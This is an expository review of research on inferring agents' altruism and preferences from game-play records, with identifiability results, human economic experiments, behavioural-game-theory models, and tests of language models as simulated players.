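### Separating self-interest from concern for others

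Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how to separate what agents want for themselves from what they want for others. They assume that the reward of agent i in a group of n is

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the sum is over the other members of the group, and αᵢ is the agent's altruism. An agent with α = 0 is selfish. With α = 1, it cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and with a negative α, it wants them to do badly. If every agent has α = −1, the game is zero-sum, and if every agent has α = n − 1, they all share one goal.

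Suppose a chef can leave a clean plate within a colleague's reach, which lets the colleague earn 4. A chef with α = 0.5 values this at 2. Another chef has no interest in colleagues but likes a tidy counter, and values putting the plate there at 2. The two chefs behave identically with this colleague. With a colleague who would earn only 1 from the plate, the helpful chef values leaving it at 0.5 and the tidy chef still values it at 2.

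How many groups does an observer need? If the noise level is known, each agent's behaviour in a group gives the equation

(1/λ) log πᵢ(a|s) = rᵢ(s, a) + αᵢ r̄(s) + γE[Vᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s)

where r̄(s) is the average own reward that the others earn in state s. It is the single-agent equation with an extra term for altruism. Even an observer who knows every α can't determine the own rewards from one group, because potential-based shaping can change them without changing behaviour.

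Seeing the agent in two groups helps if the colleagues behave differently enough. The transition probabilities, averaged over the colleagues' actions, must satisfy the rank condition for a lone agent in two environments (a rank of 2|S| − 1 for |S| states). For a selfish agent, meeting this condition determines its own reward up to a constant. If the agent cares about others, the observer must also know the colleagues' own rewards, so each colleague must also appear in two sufficiently different groups.

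Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem covers the case where the observer doesn't know any agent's altruism, α. If n + 1 agents play in groups of n, and each agent appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, the observer can recover each agent's α exactly and their own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, such as the three possible pairs among three chefs.

The proof asks whether a wrong value of αᵢ could escape notice. Raising αᵢ by δ adds δr̄(s) to the right-hand side of the equation, so something else would have to cancel it. The values Vᵢ can't, because under the rank condition they can shift only by a constant, while r̄(s) varies from state to state. The agent's own reward can't either, since it must be the same in both groups but r̄(s) differs between them. The observer could instead shrink the colleagues' rewards, but these would then no longer explain how the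 colleagues themselves behave. (Villin and Dimitrakakis assume a unique quantal response equilibrium, but this argument works for whichever one the agents played.)

The theorem also needs an unstated condition, that an agent's actions can affect its colleagues' rewards. In a one-shot game with rewards of this form, each player's reward depends only on that player's action, so altruists and egoists behave the same. Even so, the rank condition holds automatically, because a game with one state needs a rank of only 1.

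The stag hunt doesn't fit the formula directly, since the value of playing Stag depends on the partner's action. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest treating joint outcomes as states, which gives four states: choosing, sharing a stag, sharing a hare and failing to match. The rank would have to be 7, but it can't exceed 5, because actions matter only in the choosing state. So no set of partners could determine all of the hunter's own rewards. For example, a hunter who enjoys chasing stags and one who prefers eating them can respond in the same way to every partner. But two partners are enough to work out that response, so predicting behaviour with a new partner can require less than meeting the rank condition.

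### Two ways to estimate altruism

Real records are finite, and an observer usually can't verify the rank condition, so Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods. Both start with a prior, an assumption about which rewards and altruism levels are plausible before seeing any data, and combine the evidence from all the groups.

The direct method proposes rewards and altruism levels, finds the quantal response equilibrium for each group, and calculates the probability of the recorded actions in that equilibrium. This requires solving a game for every proposal and assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium exactly.

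Their other method first estimates which policies could have produced each group's record, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. The weight falls exponentially with a measure of how far the policies are from optimal. One measure is a noisy version of the Nash gap, which requires finding each agent's best response. Another, the policy stability gap, takes less computation. It compares each agent's policy with the noisy response that the proposed rewards would produce against the same colleagues. The agents no longer have to be exactly in equilibrium, but Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that these measures may not describe human irrationality well.

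The experiments used random games with 512 states and five actions, played by groups of three drawn from a pool of four agents. Each method received 200 recorded trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among all four possible groups. The table gives the error in the estimated altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
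| Behaviour first, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Behaviour first, noisy Nash gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

MAMQL is an earlier method that infers rewards by learning the values of actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL and MA-AIRL to estimate altruism but not to combine several groups, so the fair comparison is in the last column.

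The direct method did surprisingly well with only one group. The simulated agents were in a quantal response equilibrium, as the method assumes, and the prior may have helped it choose among the rewards that fit. It was less reliable in games with four players drawn from a pool of six, where its errors grew with more trajectories. Inference from a single group was extremely difficult in those games, and using five groups reduced the errors considerably. Adding more groups eventually made the results worse, because the total number of trajectories was fixed and each group had fewer.

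### The unkind helper

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. Three chefs work in pairs to cook and deliver tomato soup. One gets a reward for delivering, another for cooking, and the third for both. All are selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. A spiteful chef may, for example, block the pot.

The researchers wanted to replace one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set anywhere from −8 to 8. The AI partner acts on the inferred own reward of each chef, and the altruism level sets how much weight it gives to the remaining chef's reward. It therefore has to behave kindly even though the recordings contain no kind behaviour. For each level, they compared the remaining chef's total reward with what that chef would have earned beside a partner who knew the true rewards. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

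| Method | Error in the chef's reward | Error in the partner's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, three pairs recorded | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| Behaviour first, one pair recorded | 0.330 | 0.340 |
| MAMQL | 0.450 | 0.254 |
| Cloning | 0.548 | 0.188 |

The total number of recordings was the same with one pair as with three, so the variety of partners accounts for the drop from 0.330 to 0.025. Cloning had the second-lowest policy error but the highest error in the chef's reward. This comparison puts cloning at a disadvantage, because a clone repeats the old behaviour whatever level of altruism the designer chooses.

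With MAMQL, raising the AI partner's altruism didn't make the remaining chef better off, and sometimes made the chef worse off. A partner that acts on wrongly inferred rewards helps the chef get something the chef doesn't want. If a chef blocks the pot to annoy a colleague, and the observer concludes that the chef enjoys standing there, an altruistic partner would keep that spot free for the chef instead of bringing tomatoes. The more weight it gave to the chef's supposed wishes, the less soup they would make. Anyone who builds a helpful agent this way should therefore test whether its partner's welfare rises, not just whether the agent is pursuing the rewards it inferred.

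### What the observer and the agents must know

These results come from small simulated worlds. The kitchen has 3,420 states, and Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest environments they could handle without neural networks. The observer also has to know how every combination of actions changes the state, to evaluate a policy under the proposed rewards. In a real kitchen, somebody would have to estimate those changes from the same recordings.

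The preprint *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also tests, in its appendix, how much the results depend on the prior. Before any data are considered, the prior treats rewards near the middle of the allowed range as most likely. When the researchers made this assumption very weak, the estimates of agents' own rewards became no better than random guesses. Inference was also difficult when the assumption was very strong, or when the recorded agents acted almost at random or almost without error. So with a realistic amount of data, inference may fall far short of the exact recovery that the theorem proves possible with perfect knowledge of the agents' policies.

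The agents must know one another's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other, and note that otherwise behaviour would change as the agents learned. But their method needs new combinations of agents, and people in new groups are often strangers. Suppose the helpful chef believes that the new colleague would get a reward of 4 from the clean plate, when it is really 1. The chef leaves the plate as often as before, and the observer mistakes this helpfulness for a love of tidiness.

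People also infer what others want as they interact. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) criticise the best-known theories of reciprocity for leaving out this ability to infer hidden mental states. A model of the chefs would also need to include it, with each chef updating their beliefs about the others from shift to shift.

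### Do people treat every partner alike?

Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that an agent's altruism stays the same with every partner. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and experiments with people suggest that it is a serious one.

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 899 people chose between pairs of payments to themselves and a partner. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a human partner or one of several kinds of machine partner, and estimated how much weight people put on the partner's payoff. When people were earning more than a human partner, they put a weight of 0.35 on the partner's payoff and 0.65 on their own, so they would give up about £0.53 to get the partner another £1. With a machine whose earnings went to a person, the weight on the partner's payoff was about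 0.25. It was close to zero when nobody received the machine's earnings, or when people didn't know where the money went.

The drop to zero doesn't contradict fixed altruism, because someone who cares about everyone equally still has no reason to give up money that no one will receive. Comparing a human partner with a machine that earns money for a human is a better test, because a person benefits in both cases. People chose the less selfish option 30 percent of the time with the human and about 24 percent with the machine. Altruism also depended on who was ahead. When people were earning less than their human partner, the altruism weight was slightly negative, at −0.07. A single altruism weight per person can't represent this, even if the partner never changes.

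Von Schenk and colleagues also tested for reciprocity by letting the partner make a kind or unkind move first. A kind move by a human increased the weight on the partner's payoff by 0.13, and an unkind move increased it by 0.10. The difference is small, so this experiment is only weak evidence that people respond differently to kindness and unkindness.

The evidence that people treat particular partners differently is stronger in communities where everyone knows everyone else. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) studied 496 people in four Colombian communities. Participants saw photographs of the other adults in their community and, for each one, could give coins, take coins or pay to reduce that person's earnings. The choices were confidential. Participants separately marked the people they considered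 especially generous or selfish.

People tended to give to those who gave to them. The correlation between the two directions of giving was between 0.61 and 0.72, after allowing for how much each person gave and received overall. People also gave more to those they rated as generous (correlations of 0.75 to 0.85). In three of the communities, they were much more likely to punish those they rated as selfish (0.73 to 0.82). In the fourth, punishment was too rare to tell whether this was so. Nobody could see who had given what, so people couldn't have been responding to each other's giving during the games. The pattern probably reflects existing relationships. The correlations can't show whether people were repaying past favours, helping relatives or supporting friends, but in each case their altruism would depend on the partner.

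Even a small dislike of one partner can mislead an observer who assumes fixed preferences. Suppose the hunter dislikes the coin-tosser, so that sharing a stag with him is worth 2 instead of 3. The hunter then plays Stag with him 62 percent of the time instead of 73. The observer infers that x = 3.07 and y = 2.07, which makes a shared hare seem worth twice its real value. The observer then predicts that the hunter will play Stag 17 percent of the time with the partner who plays it 10 percent of the time, whom the hunter neither likes nor dislikes. The hunter actually plays Stag with that partner 35 percent of the time.

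The observer could infer a rule that sets an agent's altruism level, such as "care more about people who have been kind". This is more promising than estimating a separate level for each partner, which would give ten agents 90 levels instead of 10, and no level for a partner the agent has never met. To infer the rule, the observer has to record who did what to whom. It also has to record what each agent had heard about the others, because a chef who has just heard that a new colleague blocks the pot may be unfriendly from the first shift.

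Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, used a model in which concern for others can depend on who is ahead and on how the other person has behaved. They found three types of people, who stayed in the same type over time. Estimating each person's preferences separately improved predictions only slightly, so an observer with little data on someone might do well enough by identifying that person's type. *The stability of conditional cooperation* found less stability. It measured three times over five months how willing people were to cooperate if others did, and nearly half of them changed type at least once.

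Reciprocity can also be a strategy instead of a preference. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* distinguishes people who repay kindness for its own sake, even in anonymous games played once, from those who repay it because they expect to benefit later. Both kinds may help the same colleagues for months, and watching them with different partners won't tell them apart if they expect every partnership to continue. On a colleague's last day, the strategic helper no longer has a reason to help, unless the next colleague is watching.

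## Does human play in some games predict human play in others?

A colleague's last day changes the game only slightly, but laboratory experiments can change it much more. Experimenters show people an unfamiliar table of payoffs, let them choose once without learning the result, and then show them a different table. Since the payoffs are amounts of money, the observer knows most of what the players stand to gain. The observer knows less about how the players reason about one another, and whether they reason the same way from one table to the next.

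### Models of a first choice

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in which people's choices give clues to their reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. In the level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton (2026) report in *General Social Agents* that among 108 students, 6 percent asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. Asking for 17 was the best reply to this group because it paid 17 shekels plus a 30 percent chance of 20 more, or 23 on average.

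In most games no choice is as obvious as 20, so modellers usually assume that level-0 players choose at random. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004), players expect a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one below their own. This can reverse the level-k model's prediction, as it does in Chicken. A level-1 driver expects the other driver to toss a coin, and swerves because swerving loses 0.5 on average while going straight loses 4.5. A level-2 driver in the level-k model expects the other to swerve, and so goes straight. In a cognitive hierarchy with the usual proportions (22 percent at level 0 and 33 percent at level 1), a level-2 driver expects two in five opponents to toss a coin and the rest to swerve. That means one in five will go straight, which is enough to make swerving the better choice. All the higher levels swerve too,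 so the model predicts that only 11 percent of drivers go straight.

Both models assume that everyone above level 0 calculates perfectly. The quantal cognitive hierarchy instead adds the noise of a quantal response at each level.

Modellers can also change their assumptions about what players want. Suppose one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. A responder who cares only about their own money accepts any positive offer. A simple model of social preferences subtracts the difference between the two payoffs from the player's own payoff. Rejecting is then worth 0, so the responder rejects an offer of 2 dollars, which is worth 2 − 6 = −4, but accepts an offer of 4 dollars, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

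A neural network can predict play without these assumptions. It takes the payoff table as input and outputs the probability of each choice. Researchers train it until these probabilities match recorded choices.

### Early tests on held-out games

James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared behavioural models on pooled experimental data in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) and found that the quantal cognitive hierarchy model predicted best. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), they improved the predictions by replacing the level-0 player, who chooses at random, with one who follows simple rules, such as choosing the action with the best possible outcome or the one that could lead to the fairest split. Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) then trained a neural network called GameNet to learn the level-0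 behaviour from data.

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, tried an easier task, predicting the most common choice in each game. They used 86 laboratory games with three actions per player, and tested each model on games they had not used to fit it. Guessing at random is right in 33 percent of games. Nash equilibrium was right in 42 percent, the level-1 choice in 72 percent, and a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the game) in 77 percent.

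They then looked at the nine games that the tree predicted correctly and level-1 did not. The table shows a player's own payoffs in one of them.

| Action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Average | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 21 | 38.7 | 81% |
| 2 | 41 | 0 | 40 | 27.0 | 6% |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 46.7 | 13% |

Against a random opponent action 3 pays most on average, but it can also pay nothing. Most people chose action 1, which pays slightly less and varies less. Fudenberg and Liang explained this by risk aversion, which they modelled by raising payoffs to a power below 1. With square roots, for example, action 1 averages 6.1 and action 3 averages 5.4. (Action 1 is also the best reply to itself, so this game alone can't separate risk aversion from equilibrium reasoning.)

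With this change, the level-1 model correctly predicted the most common choice in 89 percent of a new set of games with random payoffs. But random games tend to be strategically simple, so Fudenberg and Liang used an algorithm to generate 200 games in which the model was likely to fail, and recruited 40 people to play each one. The model did fail in many of these games, and a rule that selects an action from an equilibrium both players prefer to every other equilibrium predicted play better. A hybrid model that used one of these two rules for each game predicted the combined data better than either rule alone. The 89 percent accuracy therefore depended on which games Fudenberg and Liang had sampled, as well as on how people reason.

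### Over 90,000 choices in small games

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested the models on far more games. They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and payoffs between 1 and 50 points, counting each game twice, once from each player's side. Every game had an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The 4,673 participants made 93,460 choices, each playing 20 different games against changing opponents with no feedback until the end.

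Zhu and colleagues repeatedly split the games at random, fitted each model to most of the games and used it to predict how often people chose each action in the rest. They report each model's completeness, which is its improvement over predicting even odds as a share of the neural network's improvement. The last column below gives each model's typical error in percentage points, calculated from the model's squared error.

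| Model | Completeness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds in every game | 0% | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 24% | 40 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 16 |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 15 |
| Best model with fixed parameters | 86.5% | 13 |
| Level-2 with noise that varies by game | 96% | 10 |
| Neural network | 100% | 9 |

The 24 percent for Nash equilibrium is generous because it reflects only how well the predictions followed differences between games. Zhu and colleagues scored it this way because its typical error was larger than that of always predicting even odds. The neural network probably has little room to improve. With about 39 choices per game, even a perfect model would typically miss the recorded frequencies by 6 or 7 percentage points through chance.

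The best fixed-parameter model assumes three levels of reasoning, risk aversion, and players who may misjudge how noisy their opponents' choices are. A quantal response equilibrium that also includes risk aversion and such misjudgments reached 86 percent. These games therefore hardly distinguish three-level reasoning from a noisy equilibrium, and a good fit is weak evidence for either.

To find out what the fixed models were missing, Zhu and colleagues kept the formula for quantal response and let a neural network set its parameters separately for each game. Letting the noise vary recovered most of the missing accuracy, because people responded to payoffs much less sharply in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues then summarised this variation in an index of complexity. Games score higher if they take more steps of reasoning to solve, if payoffs vary more, or if comparing two actions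 means weighing a gain in one case against a loss in another. They score lower if one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff.

In a second experiment, 1,008 new people played 500 new games from the same generator. The models ranked in much the same order as before. People took longer and were less certain of their choices in games that scored higher on the index, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

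These results matter for inferring preferences because the calculations for the two hunters assumed λ stays the same in a new game. If a more complicated game halved λ, an observer who still assumed the old value would conclude that the hunters now valued both animals half as much. Predicting λ from the game's features could prevent this mistake, although the index explains only a third of the variation in the estimated noise.

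The index may also count some concern for the opponent as complexity. Its largest coefficient is on the difference between the player's highest possible payoff and the opponent's, and choices look noisier when the player has more to gain than the opponent. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people care most about a partner's earnings in roughly this situation. The fitted models don't include concern for others, so they can only treat a player's decision to give up money to help the opponent as noise.

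### Predicting without beliefs about others

An observer could try to predict people's play by assuming that they never think about what the other player will do. Fitting a neural network isn't enough to show how much of their play this assumption can predict, because the network may learn to reason strategically without anyone intending it. *ElementaryNet* (D'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) proves that the supposedly non-strategic part of GameNet can reason strategically. With suitable settings, it finds which of the opponent's actions could give them the highest payoff and responds to that action.

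ElementaryNet is a network designed so that it cannot reason strategically. For every outcome, it reduces the two players' payoffs to a single number, such as their sum or difference. It may use several such numbers, but it processes each one separately and then averages the resulting predictions. Strategic reasoning requires the opponent's payoffs to predict their choice and the player's own payoffs to respond to it, and the reduction discards some of this information. The network can still represent a player who hopes for the best outcome, fears the worst or looks for a fair one.

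D'Eon and colleagues used 26,553 choices in 366 games from twelve studies. They held out a random tenth of the games for testing and repeated the procedure 250 times, because the results depended heavily on which games they held out. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters. When they added one level of players who respond noisily to ElementaryNet's predictions, the combined model predicted as well as GameNet. So to predict accurately in these games, a model must include some players who hold beliefs about others, but those beliefs can be simple. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, perhaps because the model then overfitted the training data.

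The models couldn't learn how people respond to higher stakes because D'Eon and colleagues rescaled each game's payoffs to the same average and spread, partly to correct for inflation over three decades. Halving every payoff therefore doesn't change these models' predictions, although it makes choices noisier under quantal response with a fixed λ.

### Games of a different kind

Except for Fudenberg and Liang's designed games, the held-out games in all these tests came from the same source as the training games. In d'Eon and colleagues' data, 200 of the 366 games came from one study, so the training set usually contained games very similar to a held-out one. A model that does well on such games may do badly on a different kind. Zhu and colleagues' neural network can't accept a game with three actions per player, because its input is a list of exactly eight payoffs.

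In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how well a model fitted to one source of data predicts data from another. They applied it to how people value lotteries, not to how people play games. They collected 44 samples, each recording the sure amounts that a different group of people considered as good as given lotteries. They fitted each model to one sample, measured its error on another, and repeated this for all 1,892 ordered pairs of samples. The range of the middle 90 percent of a model's errors is a forecast interval for its error on a new sample.

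If the new sample is the 45th and all 45 are drawn in the same way, the interval contains the new error with a probability of at least 86 percent. The transfer of interest is then equally likely to be any of the 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs of samples. Of these pairs, 43 in 45 don't involve the unseen sample, and 90 percent of those have errors inside the interval, so the probability is at least 0.9 × 43/45.

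The guarantee assumes that the new sample is drawn in the same way as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues extend it to cases where a given kind of sample may be up to Γ times more or less common among new samples than among old ones. For Γ = 2, the interval widens and the guaranteed probability falls to about 81 percent. An observer who doesn't know Γ can still compare two models by checking whether one has the lower worst-case error for every value of Γ.

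When the training and test data came from the same sample, two general machine-learning methods did slightly better than standard economic models of risk in 38 of 44 samples. Across samples they did worse than the economic models, and the upper ends of their forecast intervals were roughly twice as high. The gap depended on whether the lotteries changed. When people in 30 countries valued almost the same set of lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. When the people were the same and the lotteries changed, the economic models did much better.

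One of their examples shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. A decision tree trained only on this fact predicts 3 for every lottery, while an economic model fits it by adjusting its risk aversion. For a new lottery that pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, the tree predicts 3, even though the lottery always pays at least 10. The economic model predicts about 10.9, close to the 11 that people report in the example.

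We might expect the same pattern in games, where a new payoff table also requires extrapolation, but the lottery data can't establish this. Andrews and colleagues mention two studies that tested transfer between games. Külpmann and Kuzmics (2022) fitted models to games with two actions per player and tested them on games with three, and Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) tested whether models of learning transferred between repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In the lottery data, the machine-learning methods improved relative to the economic models when trained on three samples instead of one, so a neural network trained on many kinds of games might transfer better than one trained on a single kind.

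### Language models in place of players

A language model can accept any game described in words, whatever its rules or number of actions. Manning and Horton asked whether instructions based on a theory of reasoning could make such a model predict how people play new games. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without special instructions, it chose 19 shekels in the 11-20 game 87 percent of the time, which few of the students did.

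Manning and Horton wrote ten short instructions, most of which describe levels of reasoning, and looked for the mixture that best matched the 108 students. In that mixture, 47 percent of the simulated players varied between levels 1 and 3, and 34 percent between levels 0 and 5. They then tested the mixture on two variants that other students had played. One paid 17 shekels for any request below 20, so undercutting further cost nothing, and the other added a bonus for asking for 20 when the opponent asked for 11. They measured the extra log loss from using a prediction in place of the true frequencies. The mixture reduced this loss from 0.93 to 0.15 in the first variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the second.

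They also tried instructions unrelated to reasoning. A set of simulated players who each always picked one number matched the original students perfectly but failed on the variants. When the candidates were historical figures, the fitting procedure gave 89 percent of the weight to Julius Caesar, who predicted play little better than the model without instructions, even in the original game. Testing on the variants identified mixtures that would have failed in a new game.

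The reasoning mixture also predicted the play of 955 newly recruited people in four new games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. Its extra log loss was 53 to 73 percent lower than the plain model's.

The largest test covered a family of 883,320 games that differ in the range of numbers, the guaranteed payment, and the size and condition of the bonus. In one example, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive that number minus two, and both get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random, and 4,249 people each played one of them, about three people per game. The mixture had been fixed months earlier. The table compares it with four other predictors, using a geometric mean over games.

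| Compared with | Probability given to people's actual choices | Reduction in log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 times as high | 0.62 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 times as high | 0.56 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times as high | 0.46 |
| Uniform guess | 1.22 times as high | 0.29 |

In the last row, the mixture has its smallest advantage over a uniform guess, which means that the uniform guess predicted people better than the other three did. The mixture's wide margin over those three is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The cognitive hierarchy was also at a disadvantage, because Manning and Horton took its one parameter from older experiments and used the version in which everyone above level 0 responds perfectly. A quantal version would have made less extreme predictions and might have done better.

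The mixture's most likely number still matched people's choices in 24 percent of cases, compared with about 9 percent for a random guess. Because Manning and Horton sampled the games at random, the averages in the table hold, within their margins of error, for the whole family of games. They don't extend to games outside it, such as an auction or a route choice.

### Predicting one person's next game

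Predicting how a group divides its choices is easier than predicting what a particular person will do. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individuals' choices, using data from ten roles in eight well-known games, including dividing money with a stranger, contributing to a public good and deciding how much to entrust to another player. They described each person to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, by a short list of trait scores, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The scores could also cover fairness, trust and strategic sophistication.

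The study left out one game at a time for each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. It found the scores with which the language model best reproduced the person's choices in the other games, then used those scores to predict their choice in the missing game. The language model's error was 1.11 times that of a conventional machine-learning model that was also given data on how other people had played the missing game. Using a randomly drawn person's choice as the prediction gave 1.43 times the conventional model's error, and using a random number gave 1.73 times.

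The 1.11 is somewhat optimistic, because Jackson and colleagues report the result for the number of traits that worked best in each game. The comparison with a random person may also make the method look better than it is, since the variation between people adds to the error of a random draw. If choices followed a bell curve, always guessing the median choice would reduce that error by a factor of about 1.4, from 1.43 to roughly 1.01. The exact figure depends on the game, but guessing the median could be as accurate as using the personal scores, although it requires data from the missing game and the scores don't. So the experiment shows that the method can predict reasonable behaviour in a game it has no data on, but is weaker evidence that it identifies what is distinctive about each person.

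Better language models may not help much. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes a test in which models predict a person's play in one game from their choices in other games. Average errors ranged only from 25.3 to 27.9 across eleven models, with the small Qwen3-4B at 27.9 and the much larger Claude Opus 5 at 25.8. One possible reason is that a few choices in other games contain little information about play in a new one, however well a model interprets them.

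### Stable preferences or shared habits?

The most accurate predictions here are about groups, and they don't depend on individual preferences. Zhu et al. and d'Eon et al. each fit the same parameters to everyone. Their models succeed because many people respond to a rough guess about the opponent, avoid actions with very uneven payoffs, and make more mistakes in complicated games. Risk aversion is a preference, but adding it raised the completeness of a noisy level-1 model only from 77.5 to 82 percent. The experimenters had already supplied the rest of the utility function by printing the payoffs.

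Preferences matter more in games that require little reasoning about other players. Someone dividing money with a stranger who has no say does not need to predict what the stranger will do. In Jackson and colleagues' data, fairness was the most useful single trait for matching the range of choices in this game, while strategic sophistication was the most useful in a contest to guess what others will guess. So choices in one of these games may reveal little about choices in the other. Bruhin and colleagues' types, which describe how people treat others, did predict behaviour in further games, but those games were also about treating others well or badly.

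Jackson and colleagues warn that the names of the traits are not evidence of motives. They repeated the fitting with traits such as a preference for the colour orange and the amount of milk someone takes in coffee. Even one of these traits matched people's choices considerably better than using no trait, because changing the score changes what the language model does, and the fitting procedure can select whatever happens to match. The economic traits matched choices better than these did once the description contained two or more traits. That suggests the economic traits capture something systematic, but not that a person with a high altruism score is altruistic.

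A change in habits can also be hard to distinguish from a response to incentives. Manning and Horton's recruits chose numbers nearer the top of the range in the basic 1-10 game than the students had in the equivalent 11-20 game. Manning and Horton suggest that the new players may have had different beliefs about how others reason, since level-k players would play both games alike. But the bonus had also shrunk from 20 to 10. Against the students' frequencies, asking for 17 in the old game paid 3 shekels more on average than the safe 20. In the new game, the equivalent choice of 7 would pay 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 on average, no more than the safe 10. People who respond to payoffs would therefore choose higher numbers in the new game even with the same beliefs.

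Habits of reasoning may also matter less as people gain experience. Nearly all these experiments record first choices without feedback, whereas the students in the market-entry experiment saw their results after every round. A model of first choices might predict traffic on the first morning of the town's new road, but the planner also needs to know which routes drivers will settle on after months of trying others.

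An experimenter could separate beliefs from preferences by telling players exactly how often their opponent will choose each action. If people's choices then changed as their estimated beliefs predict, those estimates were probably right. A computer is the easiest opponent to use for this, but people care less about a machine's earnings than about a person's, so playing against one could also change their preferences. Using the recorded choices of earlier human players, and paying those players for the result, would avoid this.

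## Do language-model agents show the same preferences from game to game?

An experimenter can easily tell a language-model agent exactly how its opponent will behave, specify in its instructions what it should want, and have the same agent play thousands of games with no memory of the earlier ones. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did all of this to test whether preferences inferred from one game predict an agent's choices in another.

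### Separating motives from mistakes

Their Preference-Behavior Model starts from a utility function:

U = [m((1 − s)X + sY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10

X is the agent's money at the end of the game, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weight m is how much the agent cares about money, and s is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money. The agent dislikes a gap between the two payoffs if q is positive and wants one if q is negative. The weights m, |q| and e add up to one, because otherwise an observer couldn't distinguish large weights from precise choices.

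The rest of the model describes how an agent might fail to maximise this utility. It may discount later rounds, look only one step ahead, choose noisily, favour its previous action, or lapse and pick at random. With eleven possible actions, the probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)·p_full(a) + ω·p_one(a)] + ε/11

Here ε is the rate of lapses and ω is how often the agent looks only one step ahead. Both p_full and p_one follow the quantal response formula, with a bonus for repeating the last action. p_full uses the discounted value of the whole remaining game, while p_one uses only the value of the next step.

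An observer who ignores these failures can infer motives that an agent doesn't have. Suppose two players each decide how many of 10 tokens to contribute in each of two rounds. Each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor, gives the other player 0.9 and does one unit of harm to the environment. The partner contributes 10 in the first round, and will do so again only if the agent contributes at least 5. A selfish agent who looks ahead contributes 5 in the first round, which costs 2 and brings in 9 later. A selfish agent who looks only one step ahead contributes nothing. If the observer assumes perfect planning, the second agent seems to have turned down a profit of 7. The observer can then mistake short-sighted selfishness for a wish to avoid the harm from 15 more contributed tokens, which requires e to be at least 7/22, or about 0.32.

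Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the weights and the failures together. They start from a prior that favours nearly perfect play, so the model infers a failure only when the weights alone don't explain the choices well. Varied scenarios help to separate the two explanations. For example, if contributions benefited the environment instead, an environmentalist would contribute and the short-sighted egoist still wouldn't. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

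### Three dilemmas and fifteen questionnaires

The agents played three games, each lasting one to five rounds. The example above is a public goods game, in which contributions cost the contributor but usually raise total earnings. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of the money they kept if their joint contribution is below a threshold. In the common-pool game, the players extract from a shared stock that regrows but can collapse, and each player's extraction lowers the other's return. The agent's partner was always a script whose rule the agent knew, such as copying the agent's last move.

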